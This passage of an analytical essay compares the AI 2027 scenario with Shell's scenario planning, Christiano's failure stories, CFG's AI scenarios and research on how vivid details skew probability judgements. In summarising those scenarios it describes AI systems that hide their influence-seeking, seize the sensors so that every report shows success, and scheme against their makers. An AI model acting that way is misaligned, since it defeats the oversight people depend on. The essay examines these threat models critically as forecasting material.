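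Nothing about mediocre architecture leads to that war. The writer could have ended with a poorer, uglier and less educated world, which is much closer to what he says he fears. He says the story isn't a forecast and is partly entertainment, and he considers the scenario very unlikely, so the story form didn't distort a forecast here. But he believes in slow decay and still ended with a war, which is good evidence that the story form pushes writers toward dramatic endings.

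Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future* (2025), which runs from 2025 to 2040, uses several subplots to portray gradual change. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo told Sun he would like to see more scenarios of this quality. He liked that it proceeds period by period and covers politics, ordinary people's lives, the technology behind the changes, and alignment. The AI Futures Project also lists Laine's scenario among earlier works good enough to have earned the $2,500 it offers for alternative scenarios.

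Several subplots let a writer follow a change in the job market without making one person cause it, because the reader can turn to politics when the job market becomes dull. But they also make the story longer and somewhat less connected. With four or five threads in each period, a reader may remember what happened in all of them and still be unsure which events caused which.

Kokotajlo doesn't favour turning points for their own sake when he judges other people's scenarios. His team held a contest and received about 15 entries, most of them poor. He marked one down because life stayed normal for years until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out and took over. He also marked down an entry in which the Pope gave a speech and the world moved on to global government.

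### Telling it without a leader

Years before *AI 2027*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, tried to describe an AI catastrophe with no main character. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he rejected the stock image of a single powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers and proposed two other kinds of failure.

The first comes from measurement, because machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure than goals they can't. It is easier to check whether a person has been persuaded than whether he now understands the truth, and easier to count reported crimes than crimes that never happened. As companies and governments use AI to improve the numbers, the numbers become a worse measure of what people wanted. Human reasoning gradually loses influence over society's direction. Some people notice that something has gone wrong, but no single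 decision caused it, and they can't agree on what to reverse.

In the second kind of failure, some AI systems come to seek influence because this helped them succeed in training. They behave well while that gains them influence. Then, under the strain of a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack, many automated systems fail together and people can't regain control. Christiano could swap one crisis for another without changing the outcome, so each is a satellite in Chatman's sense.

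He keeps the argument readable by using pairs of everyday examples and stock institutions, such as companies, police forces and legislators, instead of scenes. The essay is less precise about time as a result. He gives no dates, so a reader in 2026 can't check whether events are on schedule, as both supporters and critics of *AI 2027* can with that scenario.

Christiano's *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story* (2021) has more of a plot. AI systems take over factories, investment and eventually defence, and the economy becomes too complicated for people to inspect. People rely on sensors and other AIs to check whether things are going well. When something goes wrong, they add better sensors and retrain the AIs, which works until a larger failure gets past the new checks. In the end the AIs seize the sensors, so that every report shows things going perfectly, and stop anyone who tries to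 interfere.

Each round of failure and repair raises the stakes, as a hero's struggle would in a novel. The repetition also makes the steps rather alike and leaves it unclear who could have broken the cycle and when. Christiano warned readers that he had made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, so the story is a possible scenario but not the one he thought most likely.

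He expected AI to transform the economy over years, with many systems in use everywhere before any of them became overwhelming, and he wrote stories about an economy. This supports belief as the main cause. But he was also writing short posts for specialists, who would read an abstract argument without characters such as a president, so his audience differed as well as his beliefs. Someone who also expected slow change but wanted to hold a general reader's attention for forty pages might have written a different kind of story.

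Citrini Research, which writes for investors, found a format that general readers did finish. Its *2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as a financial memo from June 2028 that explains how the economy got into trouble. Companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies with falling sales cut costs by buying more AI. Each company's decision is sensible on its own, but together these decisions make the economy worse. Citrini introduces the memo as a scenario rather than a prediction, so it falls outside the strict definition of a scenario forecast.

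A retrospective memo can hold readers' attention without a hero because they already want to know how the money was lost. Unemployment figures and share prices supply the suspense. But a narrator writing after a crash has no reason to mention the forces that might have prevented it, such as new jobs, cheaper goods or government spending, unless they failed in an interesting way. The form also depends on there being a crash. A memo explaining that the economy had changed slowly and most people had adjusted might be a better forecast, but it would be much duller to read.

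### What remains for the story form

Presidents, companies and advisers appear in journal articles and government exercises as readily as in stories, so the story form need not be the reason they appear in *AI 2027*. Belief in a fast, secret intelligence explosion explains why so few people matter, and they would be just as few if the scenario were written as an outline. The story form better explains why outcomes depend on single events. Writers who disagree about almost everything else still tend to end with one, such as a nuclear launch, a seizure of the sensors or a crash.

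Even the sudden endings have possible explanations other than story form. Christiano argues that heavily automated systems could fail together, which would be a reason to expect a sudden end in any format. Real financial crises sometimes arrive within a week. Of these endings, only the nuclear launch in the story of mediocre AI seems to be there mainly because a story needed an ending.

The vote is the part of *AI 2027*'s plot that these other causes explain least. The games explain why leaders take part in the decision, and the team's beliefs explain why almost no one else does, but neither requires a 6–4 split. When the team changed its premises, it had the President make the equivalent decision without a vote, so it was not committed to using votes as a device. The team needed the story to branch somewhere to show two endings, and a close vote was a convenient place. On this evidence,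 story form probably had a modest effect on which moment decides the outcome and a smaller one on who is present.

The games complicate that estimate. A tabletop exercise has characters, a fixed running time and players who want something to happen before the end, so it shapes events in some of the same ways a story does. Kokotajlo lets the exercises influence what he believes is likely. If he wrote a bare outline now, it would contain what he had learned to expect from dozens of these games, and comparing it with the finished story would reveal no difference.

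## How does Shell-style scenario planning handle human choice?

The word "scenario" came into forecasting from the cinema, where early film-makers used it for the written outline of a film's scenes. By the usual account, researchers at RAND, an institute that also ran war games, wanted a name for their sketches of possible future events, and the humorist and screenwriter Leo Rosten suggested the word in the 1950s. Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist who studied nuclear war, adopted it and made it famous. Shell's history of its own scenarios (2013) traces the practice to US Air Force planners, who used it after the Second World War to anticipate surprise nuclear attacks. Kahn later rewrote such scenarios for businesses.

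Pierre Wack's scenarios for Shell have no hero, and the managers who read them make the main decision. Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's approach and wondered whether it would suit a corporation. According to an article in the Harvard Business Review (2013), he concentrated on telling plausible stories about the world around Shell, and he and his colleague Edward Newland came to define the company's method.

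### Floods, miracles and rapids

*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) explains why Shell lost faith in forecasts. From 1965 the company used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed the future would resemble the present. Wack considered such forecasts dangerous because they are often right while the world changes little, then fail at a major shift, when managers need them most.

His first attempt at scenarios, in France, failed too. He combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, into four futures. Managers already knew about both uncertainties, and the four futures suggested only simplistic, conflicting strategies.

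Wack concluded that planners must first separate the uncertain from the "predetermined", meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to appear. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Someone in Benares can predict the flood without any special gift for prophecy. The method that grew out of this has roughly four steps:

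1. Find the consequences that past events have already made unavoidable.
2. Study the forces and interests behind whatever is still uncertain.
3. Build a few contrasting worlds, including one that managers will recognise as their own view.
4. Get managers to test their plans against these worlds and revise their assumptions.

The first step for oil in the early 1970s concerned demand. American oil production had peaked, regulated prices were holding back American gas, and nuclear plants were coming online too slowly. Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20% a year. Most of the extra oil would have to come from the Middle East.

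Wack's team next asked whether the producing countries would want to supply the oil. They began to study "the characters on the stage", meaning producers, consumers and oil companies. Iran's reserves would soon start to fall, so the team expected Iran to seek higher prices and perhaps lower output. Saudi Arabia had enough oil to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but would then earn more than its government could usefully spend. When the team sorted the exporters by the size of their reserves and their ability to use the money, none had plenty of both.

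This meant that higher prices could reduce the supply of oil. Suppose a government can usefully spend $4 billion a year. At $2 a barrel it has to sell 2 billion barrels, but at $4 it has to sell only 1 billion, and it may prefer to leave the rest in the ground.

In September 1972 Wack presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers. In the three family A scenarios, oil supply broke down in 1975, when the exporters were due to renegotiate their price agreement. These scenarios differed in whether private enterprise solved the problem, government intervention solved it, or it went unsolved. In the family B scenarios, enough oil somehow turned up, as most managers believed it would. Wack designed these scenarios to destroy that belief.

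One scenario in family B, called "three-miracles", required extraordinary luck in exploration, producers willing to deplete their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no wars or accidents in a system without spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of yielding the reserves the scenario required. If there were five regions with independent odds, the chance of all five succeeding would be 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400.

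The managers enjoyed the presentation, but Wack found over the following months that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on it. He had aimed to produce a good document, and now he aimed to change how managers pictured the world.

In the 1973 version, Wack's team dropped family B and treated the disruption as certain, leaving only its date, its size and the reactions to it open. Wack compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. The team added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. They chose these delays because a new oil facility typically took 5 years to bring into service and 15 to pay off, not because they thought the delays likely.

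In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo in response to Western support for Israel in the Yom Kippur War. According to Shell, the price of crude oil rose from about $2.50 to $11 a barrel within weeks. Wack's team had been right about the disruption but had expected it in 1975.

The most famous success of scenario planning was close to a forecast, with only timing and responses left uncertain. By his own account, Wack called family A the most likely outcome in 1972, and a year later he was sure enough to discard the alternatives. Shell's history nevertheless presents these scenarios as an alternative to forecasting what is probable, and the *Harvard Business Review* article likewise holds that Shell's method was never really about prediction.

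### Interests inside the story, decisions outside it

The countries in Wack's scenarios are collective actors, much like OpenBrain or the White House in *AI 2027*. But they hardly make choices, because Wack worked out what they would do from their circumstances. He thought Iran would probably want higher prices, and remarks, "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way." Any Iranian government with falling reserves would have the same reason to raise prices.

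Wack also gave single events a small role. He listed "accidents", including political incidents, among the features of the oil market that any executive should take for granted. Similarly, a builder in the Philippines makes a roof strong because typhoons are common, and the only uncertainty is when one will hit. On this view, the Yom Kippur War set off a crisis that some other accident would have set off later.

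This is persuasive about the price of oil, but less so about the embargo. Arab governments cut off supplies to punish countries that supported Israel, and a need to make their revenues last doesn't explain that. An analysis of economic interests could show that the market was fragile without showing who would disrupt it or why.

Shell's scenarios left the important decisions, such as whether to cancel a refinery, to the company's managers, and did not include a wise executive who made them. Wack's team warned the people who ran oil exploration and production that they would lose most of their concessions. The team warned the refiners and shippers that oil was about to become a low-growth industry, in which one or two years of rising sales would no longer make up for overbuilding.

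*Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, 2005) connects such decisions to "real options", which are opportunities to invest later without being obliged to. For example, a company might buy land now and wait to see whether it needs a refinery. Scenarios can help managers notice such an option, judge what it is worth, and decide when to use it.

A planner applying Wack's approach to *AI 2027* would probably assume that the memo was likely to leak sooner or later, because 250 people share the secret and it frightens some of them. The date of the leak would matter less to the planner than the government's position when it happens. The planner would then study the interests of the people who have to respond, and would want a better explanation of their decision than a 6–4 vote.

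But Wack's division of labour depends on a reader with little power over the forces in the story. Shell could build fewer refineries, but it couldn't change Saudi Arabia's small population or Japan's lack of oil. An American president reading an AI scenario, however, could change how fast companies build AI and how closely they monitor it. If a few people can do that, a forecaster has to predict their choices too, because leaving them out would make the story less dramatic but the forecast worse.

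### Was Gorbachev a symptom?

Shell's 1983 scenarios included "Incrementalism" and "The Greening of Russia". In the second, a virtually unknown man comes to power in the Soviet Union, and a huge economic and political restructuring follows. Peter Schwartz, who ran the scenario team at the time, insists in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival would be a symptom of deeper forces already at work, and that he was not supposed to cause these changes as an individual.

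According to a review of Schwartz's book in The Systems Thinker, the Shell team had started by asking what might make the price of natural gas fall. The Soviet Union had vast reserves that it had never fully opened to the free market, so the team studied what could change Soviet policy. It identified several obscure politicians, including Gorbachev. The rise of any one of them would probably mean a new era of economic cooperation with the West.

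A list of several names fits well with the idea that the leader was a symptom. If Gorbachev had died in 1984, Shell would have watched for the next man on the list. Managers could use the leader as a signal of which scenario they were in without deciding how much he mattered as a cause. Government experts on the Soviet Union told Shell's planners that the scenario was as implausible as a fairy story.

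Later history supports only part of this. Bacon's *Writing Russia's Future* cites the economic historian Mark Harrison, who concluded that the Soviet economy was stable until it collapsed, and that the first shock was political, when the leadership dismantled the command system. Economic decline may explain why reformers were available and why colleagues listened to them, but not why the leadership dismantled the system that held the economy together. A more cautious reformer might not have done so. Treating the leader as a symptom draws attention to the pressure for change but makes it easy to overlook how he used his power.

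Bacon's history also includes a single-future forecast that treated the leader in much the same way. In 1977 the British columnist Bernard Levin predicted a Russian revolution without gunfire, led by officials then rising through the party and hiding their doubts. He wrote of one of them, "I do not know his name or what he looks like". Levin argued that such people almost certainly existed, since the Czech reformers of 1968 had also come up through the system. He suggested 14 July 1989 as the date, for neatness.

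Levin's forecast had one path, a date and a scene in which the reformers look at one another and realise they no longer need to hide. Yet he described them as a type of person the system was bound to contain. So a writer can treat leaders as symptoms of the system in a scenario forecast too.

Bacon warns against being too impressed by forecasts that came close to predicting the end of the Soviet Union, because so many people had predicted it that some were bound to get close. The dissident Andrei Amalrik was right about the collapse but expected a war with China to cause it. Even so, Bacon prefers single-future forecasts by people who know a country well. He found that two decades of published scenarios about Russia had become nearly uniform, with a standard range of outcomes too broad to help policymakers. An expert who has to commit to one future must say which causes she thinks are strongest,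 which she can avoid doing if she writes a set of scenarios.

Shell kept using scenarios in Russia. *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) uses company documents and interviews to trace its business there from 1994 to 2016. The scenarios missed some major events, but they described a world in which gas mattered more than oil, pipelines became strategically important, and the Russian government wanted control of its resources. Vecchiato argues that this helped managers notice and respond to events that nobody had foreseen. In 2009 Shell became the first foreign company to produce and export gas from Russia, and it stayed the only one for almost a decade. The study predates Shell's withdrawal after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which makes the success look less lasting.

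### Letting people choose

Shell's later planners treated human choice more explicitly. In the foreword to the company's history, Jeremy Bentham, then head of scenarios, writes that choices shape the future "just as much as" economic, political and social uncertainties do. In EarthSky's *Jeremy Bentham on scenario planning for crucial choices in uncertain times*, he includes the choices of individuals and consumers along with political ones. Individual and consumer choices are usually too small and numerous to dramatize in a scene.

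Shell's 2008 energy scenarios show how this works. In "Scramble", governments compete to secure energy supplies and neglect demand and climate change until shortages, floods and storms force them to act. In "Blueprints", groups with overlapping interests try out policies locally, and the policies spread to places where other people have similar interests. Businesses then lobby for clear rules because the patchwork of local rules is inconvenient. No leader designs this system, but a reader can still follow the plot of this diffuse process, which ends better than "Scramble".

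Shell's 2013 scenarios, "Mountains" and "Oceans", differ in who holds power. In Mountains, people who are already powerful keep control and value stability, which slows economic change but makes it easier to plan cities and develop natural gas. In Oceans, power spreads to more people, reforms speed up economic growth, and markets have more influence over which energy sources are used. Millions of people act in both scenarios, but no single leader could turn one into the other by making a different decision.

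The *2025 Energy Security Scenarios* treat AI mainly as an economic force. In "Surge", it raises productivity and growth, which increases demand for energy. In "Archipelagos", countries put their own security first, and trade and growth suffer. The third scenario, "Horizon", starts from the requirement that the world reach net zero emissions by 2050 and describes what would have to happen to meet it, so it resembles *AI 2040* more than *AI 2027*. None of the three includes an AI that schemes against its makers. Shell was studying energy, so this omission is little evidence of whether its planners would expect such an AI.

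### The company missing from its own future

Shell's planners also respond to narrative demands. Wack outlined the 1972 scenarios in a three-hour performance that attendees remembered as enthralling, and Shell's history describes them as a river that forks into two streams and then into six. Wack later thought six had been far too many, and regretted that they had no proper names to convey what drove each one. In *Scenarios*, the sequel to his first article, Wack (1985) recalls another futurist's set of six, which he found beautifully written but impenetrable. He thought managers wouldn't know what to do with it.

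Shell's planners cut the number of futures and named them, partly because people can remember only so much. Names also influence readers' judgement. "Scramble" sounds worse than "Blueprints" even to someone who has read neither scenario. In an internal report, Shell (1998) used the label TINA ("There Is No Alternative") for forces such as globalisation that its planners thought nobody could escape. Such a memorable name can discourage people from asking whether anyone could resist them.

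In a video on Shell's website, the energy analyst Amory Lovins calls scenarios a way to tell stories that change how leaders picture reality, and says that choosing the right axes is the hardest part. The choice of axes also determines whose actions the planners treat as given. Shell's history says scenarios helped the company prepare for the decline of the Soviet Union and "the rise of environmental concerns linked to CO2". Shell had little to do with the Soviet decline, but it had sold a great deal of the oil that caused the environmental concerns. When planners treat the climate problem as part of the company's surroundings, they can easily forget Shell's own contribution to it.

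Shell also tried to influence the futures it described. Wack's team warned the governments of the main oil-consuming countries about the coming crisis, and Wack presented the scenarios to the British prime minister Edward Heath and to the US State Department. The team concluded from these discussions that governments would act only after the crisis came, which was one reason it dropped family B. In the 1973 scenarios, managers read about governments that were slow to act, and no branch showed Shell's warning working.

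The historian Jenny Andersson (2021) argues in *Ghost in a Shell* that the company also used scenarios strategically to answer OPEC, the organisation of oil exporters, and the Club of Rome, a group that warned of limits to economic growth. Both had presented oil as a limited resource. Shell replied with images of a future oil market full of innovation and sustainable solutions. If Andersson is right, the planners' choice of forces was also an argument about who should control oil, even when they gave no probabilities or recommendations.

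In 2008 Shell's chief executive, Jeroen van der Veer, publicly favored one of the company's scenarios, Blueprints, saying it would produce a more sustainable future. Bentham called this controversial, and some colleagues thought the company should stay neutral about its scenarios. Their objection makes sense if scenarios exist to test whether Shell could make money in any future, but it makes less sense if Shell can affect which future arrives.

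Shell's record is hard to judge because so much of the account comes from Shell itself. The company's history opens with the claim that the 1973 crisis shocked the global economy but not Shell. Wack's figure of one third suggests that much of the company was unprepared a few months before the crisis, and he wrote that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts. The history also credits scenarios with identifying conditions that made the Arab Spring more likely, such as youth unemployment and resentment, although those conditions existed in many countries that had no revolt.

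Michael Jefferson, who worked on scenarios at Shell and elsewhere for fifty years, thinks alternative scenarios should be of great value to companies and society, but he calls the history of their use mixed (*Scenarios over 50 years*, 2022). strategy+business reports that most companies that write scenarios struggle to use them to make effective decisions. Vecchiato quotes Paul Schoemaker, one of the field's most cited researchers, who called the evidence for their effectiveness anecdotal. Shell's example shows that people can write about the future without decisive votes, but it is therefore weak evidence that doing so improves their predictions.

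### Writers who could act

In South Africa, the people who wrote a set of scenarios had some power to bring them about. Twenty-two politicians, business leaders, trade unionists, academics and activists met over six months in 1991 and 1992 at Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Cape Town. They came from the left and the right, and from the opposition and the apartheid establishment. Pieter le Roux, a professor at the University of the Western Cape, had the idea and asked Adam Kahane of Shell's scenario team to lead the meetings.

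The group wrote four stories about the years 1992 to 2002. In "Ostrich", the white minority government refuses to negotiate. In "Lame Duck", a settlement leaves the new government too weak to deal with the country's problems. In "Icarus", a democratic government spends recklessly and crashes the economy. In "Flight of the Flamingos", South Africans build carefully and develop together.

These futures depend on three successive questions: whether the sides will negotiate, whether the settlement will let a government act, and whether that government will manage money sensibly. Each is a kernel in Chatman's sense. But the participants could influence the answers, so they had good reason to put choices inside the stories. One of them, Trevor Manuel of the African National Congress, later became finance minister and had to decide whether his government would overspend, as the government does in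 the Icarus scenario.

Shell's history credits the new government's economic discipline for the rise in annual growth from 1% in the decade before 1994 to 3% in the decade after. The end of apartheid and of international sanctions would have helped too. Manuel was more careful about Mont Fleur's influence, saying in 2000 that the exercise had not led directly to government policy but that a fair amount went back to it. He said he could still recite the scenarios with his eyes closed.

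*AI 2027* falls somewhere between Mont Fleur and the Shell of 1973. A small team wrote the story, but insiders played in the team's games, and the team wanted people in power to read the result. A scene in which officials choose badly can serve as a warning to those readers. But the South African participants at Mont Fleur agreed, across deep political divisions, on the choices they themselves faced, while *AI 2027* relies on the team's guess about how other people will behave.

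One weakness of Mont Fleur is that leaders writing about the future are likely to give leaders' decisions a large part in it and neglect whatever they cannot control. A drought or a collapse in the gold price could have prevented the "Flight of the Flamingos" scenario even if no one in the room had made a bad decision.

### Nine questions with yes-or-no answers

CFG, the European think tank, combined the two approaches. Its team drew on Shell's 2025 scenarios and Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, and wrote each scenario year by year. Twenty outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland from the AI Futures Project, commented on the drafts, so the work is not fully independent of *AI 2027*.

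The team started with 25 factors and kept 9 that seemed important and reasonably independent of one another. CFG explains that each became a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions have signed a binding safety agreement. The nine questions give 512 (2⁹) combinations. The team removed those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, ruling out an all-out AI race between the United States and China without automated research eliminates 128 combinations alone. They grouped the rest into about ten types.

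The published set, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. The team considered assigning probabilities but decided against it because they wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously.

In "Plateau", the scenario of slow progress, the branch depends on the result of a training run rather than anyone's decision. A company called FrontierAI gambles on a run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and people gradually find good uses for modest tools. In the other, the gamble works, and a rival, OmniAI, releases a similar model that anyone can download, with protections against misuse. Researchers break the protections in December 2027, and hackers attack shops, logistics networks and local governments.

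FrontierAI's executives make the same choice in both endings, which differ because machine learning turns out to work differently in each. A fork like this gives readers a clear turning point without suggesting that one person with better judgment could have prevented the disaster. Choices still matter after the fork, since OmniAI decides to release its model and governments ignore calls for regulation.

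| | *AI 2027* | Shell, 1972–73 | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of futures | One path with two endings | Six in 1972; in 1973, one crisis with different national responses, and two "phantoms" | Five, with two endings each |
| Probabilities | None for the whole story; separate forecasts for some technical steps | Rough judgements, such as "most likely" | None, by choice |
| Dates | Often month by month | Crisis expected by 1975; delays of 5 and 15 years to test investments | Periods of several months or more |
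| Who decides in the story | A committee, national leaders and AIs | Governments following their countries' interests | Companies and governments |
| Where the branch lies | A committee vote | Whether there is enough oil, then how governments respond | Speed of progress and number of leading developers; in Plateau, then the result of a training run |
| Reader's role | Judge whether the path is plausible | Choose a strategy for the company | Test policies against every future |

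Each form leaves out something different. *AI 2027* shows in detail how one chain of events could work, but not how many others were nearly as likely. Shell's managers saw what would put pressure on their plans, but could forget that oil companies also affect the world. CFG's readers can compare ten endings, but without probabilities they cannot tell which deserve most of their attention. AI progress sped up in 2026 instead of levelling off as it does in Plateau, but this can't be counted as a failed forecast because CFG never said how likely a plateau was.

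Yes-or-no questions also hide differences of degree. CFG counts a developer as a clear front-runner only if it is at least a year ahead. OpenBrain leads its American rivals by less than a year in both *AI 2027* and the later scenario with close competitors, so the answer would be "no" for both. Yet OpenBrain's smaller lead in the later scenario changed who decided what to do about Agent-4.

The team cut most gradual social change before writing the scenarios. They removed public backlash from the core list because it influences other factors, and job losses and rapid adoption because they result from other factors. They also left out most day-to-day disruption and changes in particular industries to keep the scenarios manageable. Some of this reappears in the stories, but none of it is in the grid used to generate them.

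The team also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, and this omission affects the message more directly. CFG says it left them out because futures with misuse are more relevant to policy, not because futures without it are unlikely. Someone who reads the scenarios without the methodology could easily conclude that releasing such models leads to disaster. The team did not make this choice for dramatic effect, and a table of the surviving combinations would have had the same gap.

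## What do vivid actors and details do to readers' judgement?

CFG presents ten endings without probabilities, and *AI 2027* presents two. Readers of both have to work out the odds themselves, and experiments since the 1970s suggest that small changes in how a writer describes a future event can change how likely it seems.

Two events together can't be more likely than either of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

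A scenario forecast combines many claims, so each detail a writer adds should make readers less confident that the whole story will come true. In experiments, added details often make people more confident. Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. For example, a war and a recession in the same year can't be more likely than a recession that year, because every year with both is also a year with a recession.

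### The forecasters in Istanbul

The experiment closest to scenario forecasting comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by factors of ten or more.)

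Neither group saw the other's question, so no single forecaster gave contradictory answers. A forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland might also have raised her estimate for a break of any kind after reading about an invasion. Scenario writers could fairly argue that a story may make an outcome seem likelier by showing readers a route they had overlooked, and that their new estimate may then be better. The forecasters' answers depended on the description, but the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth.

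Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 1% chance, and a break in diplomatic relations after an invasion a 40% chance. The chance of both is 0.4%, but she has the 40% in mind and guesses too high. Someone who finishes *AI 2027* has spent an hour taking its earlier events as given. If a friend asks how likely the ending is, she may instead judge how likely it would be if those events had happened.

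The size of the effect varied. Among 245 students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for a California earthquake that caused such a flood. The forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, and a 0.36% chance when it was combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil effect was smaller because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. If so, the most influential causes are those that readers wouldn't have thought of themselves, and good scenarios contain many of them.

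### A motive and a portrait

Motives have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about a meek, secretive businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank several possible findings by probability. One was that he had killed an employee, and in half the students' lists he had done so to stop the employee talking to the police. The share of students who ranked the killing as more likely than the man being a drug addict was 23% without the motive and 50% with it. The version with the motive had to be less likely, because he could have killed the employee for other reasons.

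In their other problems of this type, adding a motive tended to raise estimates when the motive explained the act, seemed fairly likely in itself and wasn't obvious. For many readers of *AI 2027*, Agent-4's impatience with constraints on its work meets all three conditions. It explains why Agent-4 would work against its company, and few people would think of it unprompted.

A portrait of a person can also distort readers' judgement of probability. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most of them ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". When Tversky and Kahneman removed the portrait and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone correctly ranked "bank teller" as more probable.

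If that result carries over, the President and the committee members in *AI 2027* should not mislead readers much, because they have hardly any personality. Agent-4, whose character the scenario describes at the greatest length, would be more likely to mislead them, so critics who worry about the votes and presidents may be overlooking the greater risk.

But the Linda effect doesn't appear with every character. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a preregistered replication with 1,032 people online, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. On average, those asked about bank tellers said about 10, and those asked about feminist bank tellers said about 19. The same people read about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. They estimated that about 18 of 100 people like him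 were Republicans and about 15 were both Republicans and artists, so the fallacy disappeared. The study repeated a 2001 collaboration between Kahneman and one of his critics, not the experiment with forecasters, which had a different structure.

People seem to misjudge probabilities more often when events are connected. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 58% of 115 students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's age and another man's heart attack, the share fell to 29% of another 90 students. Aristotle wanted each event in a plot to follow from the one before, and readers seem especially likely to overestimate the probability of such sequences.

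### Easy to picture

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without explaining its cause. Before the 1976 American election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Asking some of the students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

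Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found the same pattern with events in people's own lives. People who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In another of their experiments, householders either heard about the benefits of cable television or imagined enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about them.

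How easily readers can imagine an event also affects how seriously they take it. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors read murder cases where the defendant's DNA matched a sample and he claimed this was a coincidence. The jurors took his claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. Readers can imagine a leaked memo or a close vote more easily than four hundred software purchases, so they may underrate a slow route to the same result even when a writer includes it.

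Later research found that imagining an event repeatedly strengthens the effect. Scenario writers should worry about this more than their readers, who usually read the story only once.

### Twelve safe bets

Suppose a story has twelve steps, and each is 85% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.85¹² ≈ 0.14

or about 14%.

The outcome can still be likely. Suppose only four of the twelve steps matter to it, for example that AI systems learn to do AI research and that their makers fail to control them. The other eight are details, such as which newspaper gets the memo. If the chances of the four don't depend on the details, all four will happen with probability 0.85⁴, or about 52%. Suppose also that when one of the four fails, the same outcome still comes about by some other route one time in five. Its total chance is then

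0.52 + 0.48 × 0.2 ≈ 0.62

A story with a 14% chance can belong to a class of outcomes with a 62% chance. Critics who multiply the probabilities of the story's steps have shown that the story is unlikely. They would also have to say what happens when a step fails before concluding that the outcome is unlikely.

Tversky and Kahneman noticed that people often overrate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, and underrate one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. So readers of *AI 2027* may think too much about its particular route to takeover and too little about all the others combined. But Agent-4's takeover is also a plan with many steps, and readers may underrate the many small ways it could go wrong.

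### Eight lottery tickets

Marcus uses the conjunction fallacy against *AI 2027* directly. The scenario reminds him of the Linda problem, he writes, because people love vivid, concrete stories but are bad at estimating probabilities from them. He then does a calculation. He supposes that the dark ending needs eight unlikely things to happen, gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and treats them as independent for simplicity:

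0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

That is about one in 26 billion, and Marcus concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

Most of that result comes from assuming that the conditions are independent. Some of Marcus's conditions concern technical advances, and *AI 2027* argues that AI which is good at research would make later advances much likelier. Suppose the first condition has a 5% chance of being met, and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the first is met. The combined probability is then 0.05 × 0.8⁷, or about 1%, which is more than 200 million times higher. Marcus may be right that the political choices and the machines' motives depend less on the technology, in which case the probability lies somewhere between the two figures. AI agents have also taken on a growing share of the research at leading laboratories since he wrote, so 5% now looks too low for at least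 one condition.

He also says two different things about missed steps. He writes that if one of the longshots comes late, the whole timeline moves back, which would delay the danger by some years. Elsewhere he says the entire scenario fails if any single step doesn't happen. The second claim is true of the exact story, with its dates and its domesticated humans, but it is true of AI takeover in general only if takeover can't happen another way.

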